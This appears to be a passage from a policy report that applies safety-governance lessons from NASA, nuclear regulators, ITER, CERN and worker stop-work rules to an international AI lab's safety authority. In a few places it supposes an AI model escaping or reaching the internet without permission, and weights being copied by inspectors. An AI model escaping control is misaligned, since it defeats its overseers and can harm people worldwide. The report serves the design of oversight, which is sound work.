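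NASA soon replaced the warrant system. Under Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in 2005, it set up separate lines of technical authority for engineering and for safety, and later added one for crew health. Each runs from the Administrator through a headquarters chief to named people at the centres, whose funding does not come from the project they monitor. They work alongside the project every day, which gives them the access that Vaughan thought outside bodies lacked. But the arrangement provides less independence than the Columbia board had asked for, because the engineering line runs through the centre directors, who also want programmes to bring work to their centres.

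Under NASA's project management rules, a programme manager can formally accept a serious remaining risk only after others have agreed. The technical authorities must concur on the technical merits, the safety organisation must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will bear the risk, or someone speaking for them, must consent.

Anyone who disagrees with a decision strongly enough can formally dissent. Where time allows, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their opposing arguments and recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that, and appeals can continue up to the Administrator. The joint document is useful because it stops the side with better access to management from being the only one to describe the dispute.

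The rules also let a programme manager who disagrees with a technical authority proceed "at risk" during the appeal, after informing the next level of the authority. This is sensible enough for a design choice that engineers can reverse. An AI lab should not copy it for training runs or internal deployment, because harm might happen before anyone hears the appeal.

### How the new authority might have failed

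NASA asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, to help it find a way to tell whether the Independent Technical Authority was succeeding. The team's method, described in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005), treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that the people, rules and devices that should have kept a system within safe limits did not do so. The team applied it to the organisation as an engineer would apply it to a machine.

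The team first named the hazard, which was poor engineering and management decisions leading to a loss. They wrote requirements for preventing it, for example that safety decisions must be made by well-qualified experts, and traced each one to the part of NASA responsible for it. This turned up some gaps, and some overlaps where two offices might conflict. They then considered how each part of the organisation could contribute to four kinds of failure:

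- the authority approves something unsafe;
- it forbids something safe, which frustrates the agency and costs the authority support;
- it takes too long to decide;
- it decides well, but the decision has too little effect on the design or operation of the spacecraft.

The first two resemble the errors in the political scientist Larry Heimann's model of NASA. The fourth is sidelining. The exercise produced a list of about 250 risks, and the team thought most of them were hard to dismiss.

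To find out which ones mattered most, Dulac and colleagues built a simulation from nine linked models, covering subjects such as launch rates, safety staffing and the authority's credibility. They ran it 200 times, varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long period. Its effectiveness then declined slowly, because years of success made safety look like a solved problem and funding shifted to other priorities.

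In the remaining runs, the authority rose quickly and then collapsed. It had too few people or too little support, incidents accumulated, and overworked investigators cut corners, so problems recurred and added to the backlog. Accidents eventually brought more money for safety, but by then the experts had lost their credibility, and the staff were granting large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

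Waivers were a poor early warning because they rose sharply only once risk was already climbing. A growing backlog of investigations gave earlier notice. The team also suggested watching recruitment. Engineers know which jobs carry prestige, so if the best of them stop applying to the authority, it is probably losing influence. The team identified the trusted agents as a weak point because they supplied information to warrant holders but weren't protected from budget pressure as the warrant holders were.

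The three-quarters figure does not predict how often such bodies succeed, because the researchers chose the range of assumptions themselves and built the model from interviews, accident reports and Leveson's long experience with NASA. An earlier run in which the authority lowered risk had simply assumed better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety officials. NASA replaced the warrant system too soon for anyone to compare the simulation with events. The list of ways to fail is more useful than the numbers. An AI lab should probably worry most about the backlog, since new models could easily arrive faster than the authority can examine them.

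### STS-121: an open override

The new arrangements had a public test in June 2006, when NASA met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready for STS-121, the second flight since Columbia. On the first, in 2005, a large piece of foam had again come off the fuel tank, though it missed the orbiter. NASA had since removed the section of foam responsible. The remaining concern was the ice/frost ramps, small wedges of foam covering the brackets that hold pipes and cables to the tank. In its risk ranking, NASA classed a loss caused by this foam as probable over the life of the programme and catastrophic if it happened.

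Bryan O'Connor, the chief safety officer, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned the ramps. Griffin overruled them. He thought the ranking overstated the danger. He also argued that, because the shuttle was due to retire in 2010 and the space station was still unfinished, a long delay would crowd the remaining flights together and create the kind of schedule pressure that had contributed to earlier accidents. He accepted that he was risking the vehicle, and said that if NASA lost another shuttle he would move to end the programme.

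O'Connor and Scolese put their objections on record but did not appeal, because they saw the danger as one to Discovery rather than to its crew. The astronauts could inspect the heat shield in orbit and, if they found serious damage, shelter on the space station until another shuttle came for them. Both men said publicly that they still wanted the ramps redesigned, that they believed the crew could return safely, and that NASA was taking the risk knowingly. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July.

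The safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right, just as the flights before Challenger did not prove that the O-rings were sound. The way he decided was still a great improvement on 1985, when a project manager waived a launch constraint six times without telling his superiors. This time the two officials with the relevant expertise were in the room and said no, and Griffin, as head of the agency, publicly took responsibility and gave his reasons. But the officials' objections did not amount to a veto. Both worked for Griffin, who overruled them and was also responsible for the schedule.

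An AI lab official who objected to a training run and was overruled could rarely accept the decision on the same grounds as the NASA officials. Astronauts are volunteers who know the danger and can consent to it, whereas most of the people whom an escaped or misused model could harm would not know that a decision was being made. They would also have no refuge comparable to the space station.

### Starliner: dissent with the rules in place

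By 2024 NASA had had technical authorities and a written dissent procedure for well over a decade. That June, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight, and five of its thrusters failed on the approach. The crew and controllers recovered four and docked. After months of argument, the cautious side prevailed and NASA brought the capsule back empty. The astronauts returned the following March on a SpaceX craft. The caution was justified, because another thruster failed during the empty capsule's descent, and losing its one remaining backup would have killed anyone on board, according to the investigation report as described in The Space Review's *We failed them*.

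NASA's Starliner report, released in February 2026, drew on 66 interviews about how the organisation had behaved. Some interviewees felt they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One compared arguing the opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Interviewees described safety engineers being berated, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Another interviewee told investigators that there was no clear path for resolving conflict between the teams, as Roulette reported for Reuters. NASA's rulebook did contain such a path. Part of the trouble was that the roles of the commercial crew programme, the space station programme and Boeing overlapped, so it was unclear who had the authority to decide, according to the findings reproduced by SpaceQ (2026).

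NASA bought Starliner almost as a service and deliberately kept its distance from the design. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman as saying that this left the agency without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently. NASA also badly wanted two companies able to fly astronauts. Roulette reports that officials worried Boeing might leave the programme, and that investigators linked risk acceptance to a reluctance to challenge the company. An international lab could face the same difficulty with its member states. If a government that supplied a third of the chips hinted that it might withdraw, the safety authority would come under pressure even if the treaty guaranteed its independence.

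NASA's outside safety panel, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP), was slow to see how badly the process had gone. Its *ASAP Annual Report for 2024* (2025) commended NASA's handling of the Starliner mission, according to Tribou, in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. By December 2025, the panel was saying that NASA should have declared a mishap, a formal classification that would have moved the investigation to the safety office, according to Clark (2025), in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. NASA declared one only in February 2026, about 20 months after the thrusters failed. According to NASA's announcement, the panel's next annual report listed technical authority among the connected sources of the agency's biggest challenges, along with workforce, budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft.

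The late classification points to a gap that an AI lab could easily close. NASA's safety office could investigate a mishap only if someone else classified the event as one. In an international lab, the safety authority should classify incidents itself, and certain events, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, should automatically count as serious.

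## What makes a nuclear regulator independent, and can one police an international lab?

NASA's safety officers have always worked for the agency they check, but most governments with nuclear reactors have given the final safety decision to a separate public body, which can refuse a licence or shut a plant down.

### What the international standards require

The basic rule is Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty that had 95 parties by April 2024, according to the IAEA (2024). Article 8 requires each country to have a regulator with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources", and to keep its functions effectively separate from those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It does not mention political instruction, so a government could arguably comply even if a minister instructs the regulator on a particular licence. The convention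 has no penalties. Countries report on themselves and question each other's reports at regular meetings.

The IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2010, revised 2016), known as GSR Part 1, requires governments to let the regulator make decisions free of undue pressure from changing politics, economic conditions, other departments and the companies it licenses. Governments must also give the regulator enough money and qualified staff, and must not give it duties that conflict with safety. Staff may not have a personal interest in the facilities they regulate. The regulator may take outside advice, but it needs enough expertise of its own to judge that advice. If a government agency runs a nuclear facility, the regulator must be independent of that agency too. This requirement matters most for an international AI lab, because governments would own it.

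*Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (INSAG-17, 2003), by the IAEA's advisory group of senior safety experts, deals with daily practice. It recommends writing the principles of independence into law and supporting them with systematic quality management of the regulator's own work. Quality management matters because a regulator that treats similar cases differently gives its opponents a good argument for restricting it.

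All three documents rely on a national government to pass the law, fund the regulator and then leave it alone. Several governments have failed to do so.

### Regulators that also promoted

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe. The division developing a new type of reactor controlled the money for research into the safety of existing ones. In hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its assumptions about emergency cooling. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The regulatory staff became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with its own research office, and another agency took over development.

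After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the promotional outlook the staff had brought with them still influenced the NRC.

Japan took much longer to separate nuclear regulation from promotion. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry as a normal part of their careers. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent inquiry, which in 2012 called the accident man-made.

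The inquiry described how the operators had shaped the rules meant to bind them. Their trade federation lobbied against new requirements, especially any that would apply to existing reactors. In the early 1990s a government safety commission decided that plants did not have to be able to withstand a long loss of all electrical power, and it asked the operators to write the justification. Fukushima later suffered such a loss. The inquiry thought much of the problem was that the companies knew far more than the officials did. NASA's engineers had similarly known more than its safety staff.

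In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent. The Authority is administratively part of the environment ministry but does not take instructions from it on safety. The law bars the Authority's staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, although it allowed exceptions in the first five years. The Authority can apply new standards to old reactors and shut down those that do not meet them.

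In November 2024 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority refused to let unit 2 at Tsuruga restart, its first such refusal under the post-Fukushima rules. Those rules forbid placing a reactor's essential structures above a fault that may have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. The burden of proof was on the owner, Japan Atomic Power, which could not rule out such a fault under the reactor. The company had also damaged its credibility by rewriting geological records it had submitted for the review.

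Tsuruga shows that the new regulator will hold an operator to the burden of proof. It is weaker evidence that the regulator could stop a project the government urgently wanted, because the reactor had been idle since 2011. In 2023 the government moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the law the Authority administers to one under the economy ministry. The commissioners accepted this by four votes to one. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, was the geologist who led the Tsuruga fault review.

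### How the United States withdrew its regulator's protection

Under the 1974 law, NRC commissioners served five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, reorganise, cut staff and decide applications within fixed deadlines. He also told it to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, without alleging any of the three causes.

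President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld her removal by six votes to three, as reported in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials from removal without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the ruling will probably reach other commissions that wield executive power, for example by issuing binding regulations. The NRC issues such regulations, so its commissioners have very probably lost their protection. The Federal Reserve kept its independence, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's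 Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*.

The government's case was partly about results and partly constitutional. In his order, Trump blamed the NRC for the near halt in American reactor building, and noted that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. A regulator that considers only the risks of building will overlook the harm of going without the electricity. In the law firm DLA Piper's (2026) summary, the majority reasoned that the president must see that the laws are faithfully executed, and so must be able to supervise and remove the officers who execute them. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary for the conservative Daily Signal, welcomed the end of a precedent he considered long discredited. There is also a democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner.

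Critics reply that commissioners will refuse less often if they can be fired for an unwelcome refusal. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, from an outlet founded by a Democratic lawyer, argues that the old rule largely kept the White House from interfering in the agencies. Critics also blame the lack of new reactors on construction costs at least as much as on licensing, and they object that the order gives the NRC back some of the promotional role that Congress took away in 1974. Whether that still counts as effective separation under Article 8 is arguable, and no court is responsible for deciding the question.

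It is too early to tell whether American reactors will become less safe, but a protection that had lasted half a century disappeared about 13 months after the order. A safety authority created by treaty would be harder to undo this way if no single government could dismiss its members. A national AI regulator in the United States would have no such protection, which matters if the lab is there.

### How a French regulator stopped ITER

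ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is the closest precedent for a shared laboratory subject to an outside regulator's veto. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Poole (2011) explains in *Safety at ITER* that it agreed to go through French licensing despite its legal immunities. Article 14 of its treaty (European Commission, 2006) requires it to observe the host state's laws on subjects including nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing.

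In 2013 the French regulator, then called ASN, set a hold point before assembly of ITER's vacuum vessel, a ring-shaped steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction and serve as the first safety barrier. The vessel consists of nine 440-tonne sectors. ITER treats welding the first two together as irreversible, according to its head of safety and quality, Perrier (2022), in *Tokamak assembly hold point*.

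In February 2021, ITER asked for permission to start assembling the tokamak inside the cryostat, and ASN refused in January 2022. ASN gave its reasons in *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022). ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its life than the design allowed for, and its radiation maps did not show that workers would be adequately protected. The reactor might therefore need more shielding, which is very heavy, but ITER's model of the building did not yet include the latest changes in weight. It also left out the separation of the concrete base from some of its earthquake bearings. The first two sectors were also slightly the wrong shape, so the planned welding method might not work.

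ASN had allowed ITER to pour part of that concrete base in 2014, on condition that ITER later prove the base could carry the load. By 2022 the base was in place, but ITER still had not supplied the proof. An AI lab's safety authority would face the same problem whenever it approved a training run on the promise of later safeguards. ASN could still enforce its condition because it had kept a later hold point. It also asked ITER to review the design thoroughly, preferably with outside experts, and to do nothing to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse.

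It is hard to tell how much delay the refusal caused. Perrier wrote that it had not affected the schedule so far, and ITER went on to lower the first sector into the assembly pit. Later in 2022, engineers found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which protect the magnets from heat. ITER's director-general explains in the ITER Organization's *Machine assembly* that the sector had to be taken out again. So assembly would have stopped that year even if ASN had said yes. Reaching the pipes might have been much harder if ITER had already welded the sectors together, although ASN did not know about the cracks when it refused.

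In 2024 ITER adopted a new schedule, with research starting in 2034. The schedule moved the final stage, fusion with deuterium and tritium fuel, from 2035 to 2039, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* lists the pandemic, manufacturing faults and the regulator's intervention among the causes. It describes the intervention as a brief halt, but the hold point is still in force. The regulator, called ASNR since it merged with its technical institute in 2025, wrote in its report for that year that assembly of the vessel still needed its authorisation. ASNR expected ITER to apply in 2026.

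Meanwhile, ITER has kept lowering sectors into the pit. It placed the seventh of nine on 25–26 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the last is due in mid-2027 and that teams will start joining the sectors only then. ITER can do this because the hold point, as Perrier describes it, blocks welding but not placement. By the time ASNR decides, nearly all the lifting will be done, and a refusal might mean undoing some of it. A lab could treat an AI hold point the same way, by preparing everything for a training run except the final command. The authority should therefore define the blocked step broadly enough to cover the expensive preparations.

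ASNR has been flexible on other matters. In April 2026 it exempted the vessel from pressure-equipment rules based on a type of fission reactor where pressure is the main load, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). ITER also says it cannot yet write a conclusive safety case for the reactor's whole life, so it has proposed a staged one, in which each phase of operation supplies evidence for the next. A staged case would suit frontier AI fairly well, provided the early phases are safer than the later ones.

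ITER also has an independent nuclear safety section, which carries out second-level checks and handles relations with ASNR, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). The section is part of a department that reports to the director-general, so it is independent of the engineers but not of management. As the licensed operator, ITER is responsible for the whole supply chain, so its inspectors also visit suppliers abroad. In 2025 they inspected companies in Italy, India and the United States, and examined Russia's ITER agency remotely. An AI lab with data centres in several countries would similarly need one operator responsible for all of them.

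ITER's own inspectors and the external regulator, ASNR, do not always agree. ITER's inspectors found compliance with the safety rules broadly satisfactory in 2025, but noted weaknesses in areas such as traceability. After five inspections that year, ASNR concluded that ITER was not adequately accounting for the effects of its many technical changes.

### CERN and the IAEA regulate themselves

CERN, by contrast, writes its own safety rules, and national law applies mainly where those rules leave gaps. A three-way agreement with France and Switzerland covers radiation protection and the safety of CERN's installations, building on its earlier, separate agreements with each country. French and Swiss regulators visit the site together and make recommendations, but neither has the kind of veto that ASN used at ITER.

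CERN's arrangement has worked well for ordinary hazards, but it was less satisfactory when critics claimed that the Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008, might create dangerous black holes. CERN asked a small group of physicists to assess the risk. They concluded that there was none, and outside scientists on one of CERN's own committees agreed. The reasoning was sound, because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. But no body outside CERN had the power to decide whether the machine could start, and opponents who went to court in Hawaii and Strasbourg did not stop it. An AI lab would face similar accusations and could not answer them with equally reassuring evidence from nature.

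The IAEA has its own laboratories and an internal regulator that applies the agency's safety standards to its own work. This regulator is closer to a safety authority inside an AI lab than anything at CERN. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* reports that a review team found the programme well established. The team also recommended checking whether the regulator had enough people and money, and considering formal arrangements to protect its independence, which had apparently rested partly on custom.

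### Would the other members trust the host's regulator?

ITER offers some evidence that a national regulator can police an international lab. France had competed hard to host the project, yet its regulator refused a step that the project wanted. French law helps explain this, because it gives the regulator's five commissioners six-year terms that cannot be renewed. The arrangement has also survived severe conflict between members. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still takes part despite EU sanctions. The ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026) records that in June 2026 the members jointly praised their "transparent and technically robust exchanges" with ASNR, the French regulator. They were unlikely to criticize publicly a regulator whose permission they will soon need, but they have not tried to escape its control.

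AI would put more strain on this kind of trust. A radioactive release at ITER would affect the people of Provence first, so the other members can see why France should make the final decision. An escaped or misused AI model could do harm anywhere, so the host's citizens would have no better claim to protection than anyone else.

The host would also have more to gain from a refusal. Delaying ITER brings France no obvious advantage, while stopping a shared training run could help AI companies in the host country that are still training their own models. Even if the regulator were honest, the other members would have trouble confirming it. Its inspectors would also need a close look at the lab's models and methods. An inspector with access to a model's weights might be able to copy them and so take the lab's main asset, a risk that ITER doesn't face with its reactor.

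ITER's members also knew roughly what they were accepting in 2006, because France had regulated nuclear power for decades. AI law is much newer, so a similar clause would commit members to rules that the host has not written yet. This is less of a risk for EFAI's founders, who already share EU law and courts. But the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a regulator relying on it would come in too late to block training.

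Trust would depend heavily on the host country. Other members could not rely on an American regulator whose heads the president can dismiss at will, and they would probably doubt a Chinese one at least as much. A small country with little AI industry would have fewer reasons to cheat, but it might struggle to hire enough experts or to refuse much more powerful governments.

A host-state regulator could reasonably police the data centre's fire safety and power supply, where the risks are local, but it is a poor choice as the only holder of a veto over training. The founders would do better to give that veto to the lab's own safety authority and let regulators from several member states jointly inspect the authority's work, much as the French and Swiss do at CERN. ASNR publishes a letter after each inspection of ITER, and a joint team could do the same after removing technical secrets.

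## Does giving every worker the right to stop work make it safer?

Regulators and safety officers see only a small part of the work they are responsible for, so many hazardous industries also give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt, without punishment, any task they believe is unsafe. Some designs for AI labs do the same. The right seems to help where workers can recognise the danger and get help quickly. It failed on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where the crew misread the danger.

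### Aircraft carriers and high reliability

In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work every day but had few accidents, which they came to call high-reliability organisations (*Safety in mind*, Flight Safety Australia). The best-known example is the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must suspend flights at once if circumstances call for it, without asking a superior. Officers may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

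That sailor is also one of many people watching. Before each landing, crews set the four engines that control the cables that catch the plane, adjusting them for its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening as the settings are read back. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting.

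The researchers picked organisations that were already doing well, so they could not show that the right to stop work caused the good record. Flight Safety Australia reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but over that period it also adopted angled flight decks and better landing aids.

*Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original research covered parts of larger organisations, and that those parts did not necessarily represent the whole. The Navy as a whole was much less willing to stop than its flight deck crews were. Rochlin and colleagues call it a "can-do" organisation that was reluctant to admit it was not ready. To save money, it cut two weeks from one carrier's training period, and the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, at visibly higher risk. The exercise went ahead even though any sailor could have halted a launch.

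### What happens after someone pulls the cord

Toyota's andon cord is mainly used to call for help, though it is known for letting any worker stop the assembly line. According to the company's own description, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a lamp lights and a supervisor hurries over when a worker pulls the cord. The line keeps moving to the next fixed position, where every station has finished its current job, and stops there only if the worker and supervisor have not solved the problem. They have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to solve it, according to Lean Blog (2026).

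People can respond that fast only if they are free to do so. The former Toyota manager Takehiko Harada, whose account appears in Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), wrote that team leaders should stay available instead of making parts. In quiet periods they should look into the causes of earlier calls. A false alarm therefore takes a few seconds of someone's time, and a real one may lead to a permanent repair. Workers would have little reason to keep pulling the cord without that response.

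### How often workers stop, and why they stay silent

In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) studied a water company for three months, including days on the road with its repair crews. Stopping work was routine. Operators working alone handed over at least part of the work in almost half of their jobs, usually because another crew had better tools or more people, or because their shift was about to end. They did not have to justify the decision, and they knew someone else would finish the job. If the job was urgent and no other crew was free, they carried on.

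Written instructions had much less effect. The safety checklists implied that crews should stop work if they could not meet a requirement, but the researchers saw only one job stopped for a reason on a checklist. That job was beside a railway, and the operator realised without opening the checklist that it needed a rail observer. Crews ignored requirements that they thought no crew could meet, because the next crew would have faced the same problem.

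Workers in other industries appear more reluctant. The RAD Group, a consultancy, polled 2,600 workers in 14 countries, according to Safety+Health. Nearly all had a stop-work policy at their workplace, yet more than 60% said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. Some feared being punished or ostracised, and others knew that another department would have to speed up to compensate.

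The two results are hard to compare. The water crews mostly stopped for practical reasons and did not think of these as safety decisions. The poll asked people to predict their own behaviour, and it came from a firm that advises on safety, which has some interest in finding that existing policies fail. Neither study measured whether stopping work reduced accidents.

### Why nobody stopped work on the Deepwater Horizon

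On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon's crew was sealing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico so that the rig could leave. The rig's owner, Transocean, required every employee to interrupt an operation if needed to prevent an incident. Bromwich (2011), who headed the offshore regulator, told Congress in *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* that investigators had found several reasons to stop work that day and that nobody had done so.

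The most important was a test of the cement meant to keep oil and gas out of the well. The crew reduced the pressure above the cement to see whether it would hold. Two pipes connected to the well should have shown the same pressure, but one showed more. The crew discussed the difference, ran a second test on the other pipe and saw no flow for 30 minutes. They attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", which later proved unfounded, and decided at about 7:45 p.m. that the cement was sound. They did not realise the well was flowing until 9:42. The first explosion came seven minutes later. Eleven people died, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days.

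Fear may have played a part. About a month earlier, a survey by the inspection firm Lloyd's Register found that roughly 54% of the rig's workers feared reprisals for reporting problems, Energy Voice reports. In the same survey, more than 97% felt encouraged to suggest safety improvements, according to a press report quoted in Eblin Group's *Fear Kills*. Both findings could be true, since suggesting an improvement is less risky than reporting a problem that might be a colleague's fault. The well was also behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, which added pressure to finish.

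But fear isn't needed to explain why the crew didn't stop work. The official investigation called the failure to stop a contributing cause, but found no evidence that the crew knew of the multiple anomalies, according to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety*. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reached a similar view. Its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) quotes a comment about the crew's awareness of hazards, "they don't know what they don't know," and calls stop-work rules a "weak substitute" for involving workers in managing major hazards.

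The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) identifies a different gap. The rig was sending data to shore, but apparently nobody there with authority had to review the test results before work continued. A hold point after the test would have required the crew to convince someone who had not taken part in the evening's discussion of the bladder effect. That person might also have accepted that explanation, but stopping work would not have depended on someone on the rig becoming alarmed.

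### The offshore rules since 2013

A US government rule published in the Federal Register (2013) required companies to adopt stop-work authority offshore by June 2014. The current version, in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR), gives everyone the responsibility and authority to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and reprisals are prohibited.

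Each facility must also have one person with "ultimate work authority", and everyone on board must know who it is at all times, even when several rigs are working together. That person decides when the danger has passed and work can resume, and must put the decision in writing as soon as practicable. Having one known decision-maker addresses a problem at Macondo, where investigators found that BP had not made responsibility for key decisions clear enough.

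The rule would probably not have saved the Deepwater Horizon, however, because the crew did not believe they were in imminent danger. It also lets one person at the facility decide when work restarts, and that person may be under pressure to resume. The United Steelworkers' guide, *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), defines a stronger right to stop work until the hazard has been thoroughly investigated and abated.

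### SUBSAFE and the burden of proof

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies much less on someone noticing a danger. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank during deep-diving tests in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, says a burst seawater pipe probably flooded the engine room. SUBSAFE covers the systems that keep water out of a submarine and bring it back to the surface if flooding starts.

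The programme divides power among three offices. A programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule, but can choose only designs that an independent technical authority considers acceptable. A separate safety and quality authority checks that the work meets the requirements. Slides from the U.S. Navy describe audits of each submarine before it can be certified for sea trials and unrestricted operations, and separate audits of the shipyards' policies, procedures and practices. According to a presentation by Rear Admiral Duryea, everyone from new workers to three-star admirals takes yearly awareness training and has to pass a test.

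The Navy keeps the supporting records for the submarine's whole life, and some trace a metal part back to the quarry. A part without the required evidence does not count as safe, however sound it looks. A submarine builder has to show that a pipe joint is good, whereas the Deepwater Horizon's crew carried on because nobody had convinced them that the cement had failed.

NASA (2002) studied the Navy's programme and noted strengths including its independent checks and sparing use of waivers. The interim report was dated 20 December 2002, six weeks before NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia.

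Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968. Orzalli, a former chairman of the SUBSAFE programme's oversight committee, points out that the Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA says that no certified submarine has been lost at sea.

This impressive record is weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than it first appears. Many of the earlier losses involved primitive submarines. Only three of the 16 came after the Second World War, and two of those had causes that SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent: battery explosions on the Cochino in 1949 and a collision that sank the Stickleback in 1958. The third was Thresher, and one loss is too few to establish a rate. Submarine design and navigation also improved after 1963. Britain, with a smaller fleet, has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951. The U.S. record also counts only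 losses at sea. In 2012, a shipyard worker set a fire that damaged the certified submarine Miami so badly that the Navy scrapped it.

SUBSAFE very probably prevented some floods, since its auditors look for exactly the defects that cause them. How many submarines it saved is unknown.

### Do complex systems fail anyway?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would not have expected any of these practices to prevent every disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

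The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this view against the high-reliability research in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

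No accidental nuclear war had occurred, so on the usual measure the system was highly reliable. Sagan thought this was partly due to luck. He also argued that organisations learn poorly from near misses because the people involved have reasons to hide them. Reporting one can damage a career, and commanders want to protect their units' reputations.

Macondo partly supports him. On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, the crew took at least half an hour to notice fluid entering the well. Bromwich said Transocean had not finished investigating this by the day of the disaster. Companies did not have to report such events to the regulator unless they lost control of the well, so even an honest company could leave a near miss unreported.

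The high-reliability researchers never claimed that accidents were impossible, and some of their examples were less tightly coupled than Perrow's worst cases. For example, Rochlin and colleagues note that air traffic controllers deliberately leave wide margins, such as five miles between aircraft. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both schools for confusing reliability with safety, since a component can work as designed and still contribute to an accident.

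The dispute is hard to settle with accident records, because a long safe period could be due to good practice or luck. Near misses are more informative, so hiding them is especially harmful.

### What carries over to AI training

A training run is unusually easy to stop safely, because a lab regularly saves copies of the model and can resume from the last one. Stopping halfway through sealing a well, by contrast, can itself be dangerous. In Perrow's terms, training on a fixed set of text is loosely coupled. A group of AI agents with internet access is much more tightly coupled, because their actions can affect other systems before anyone understands the first alert.

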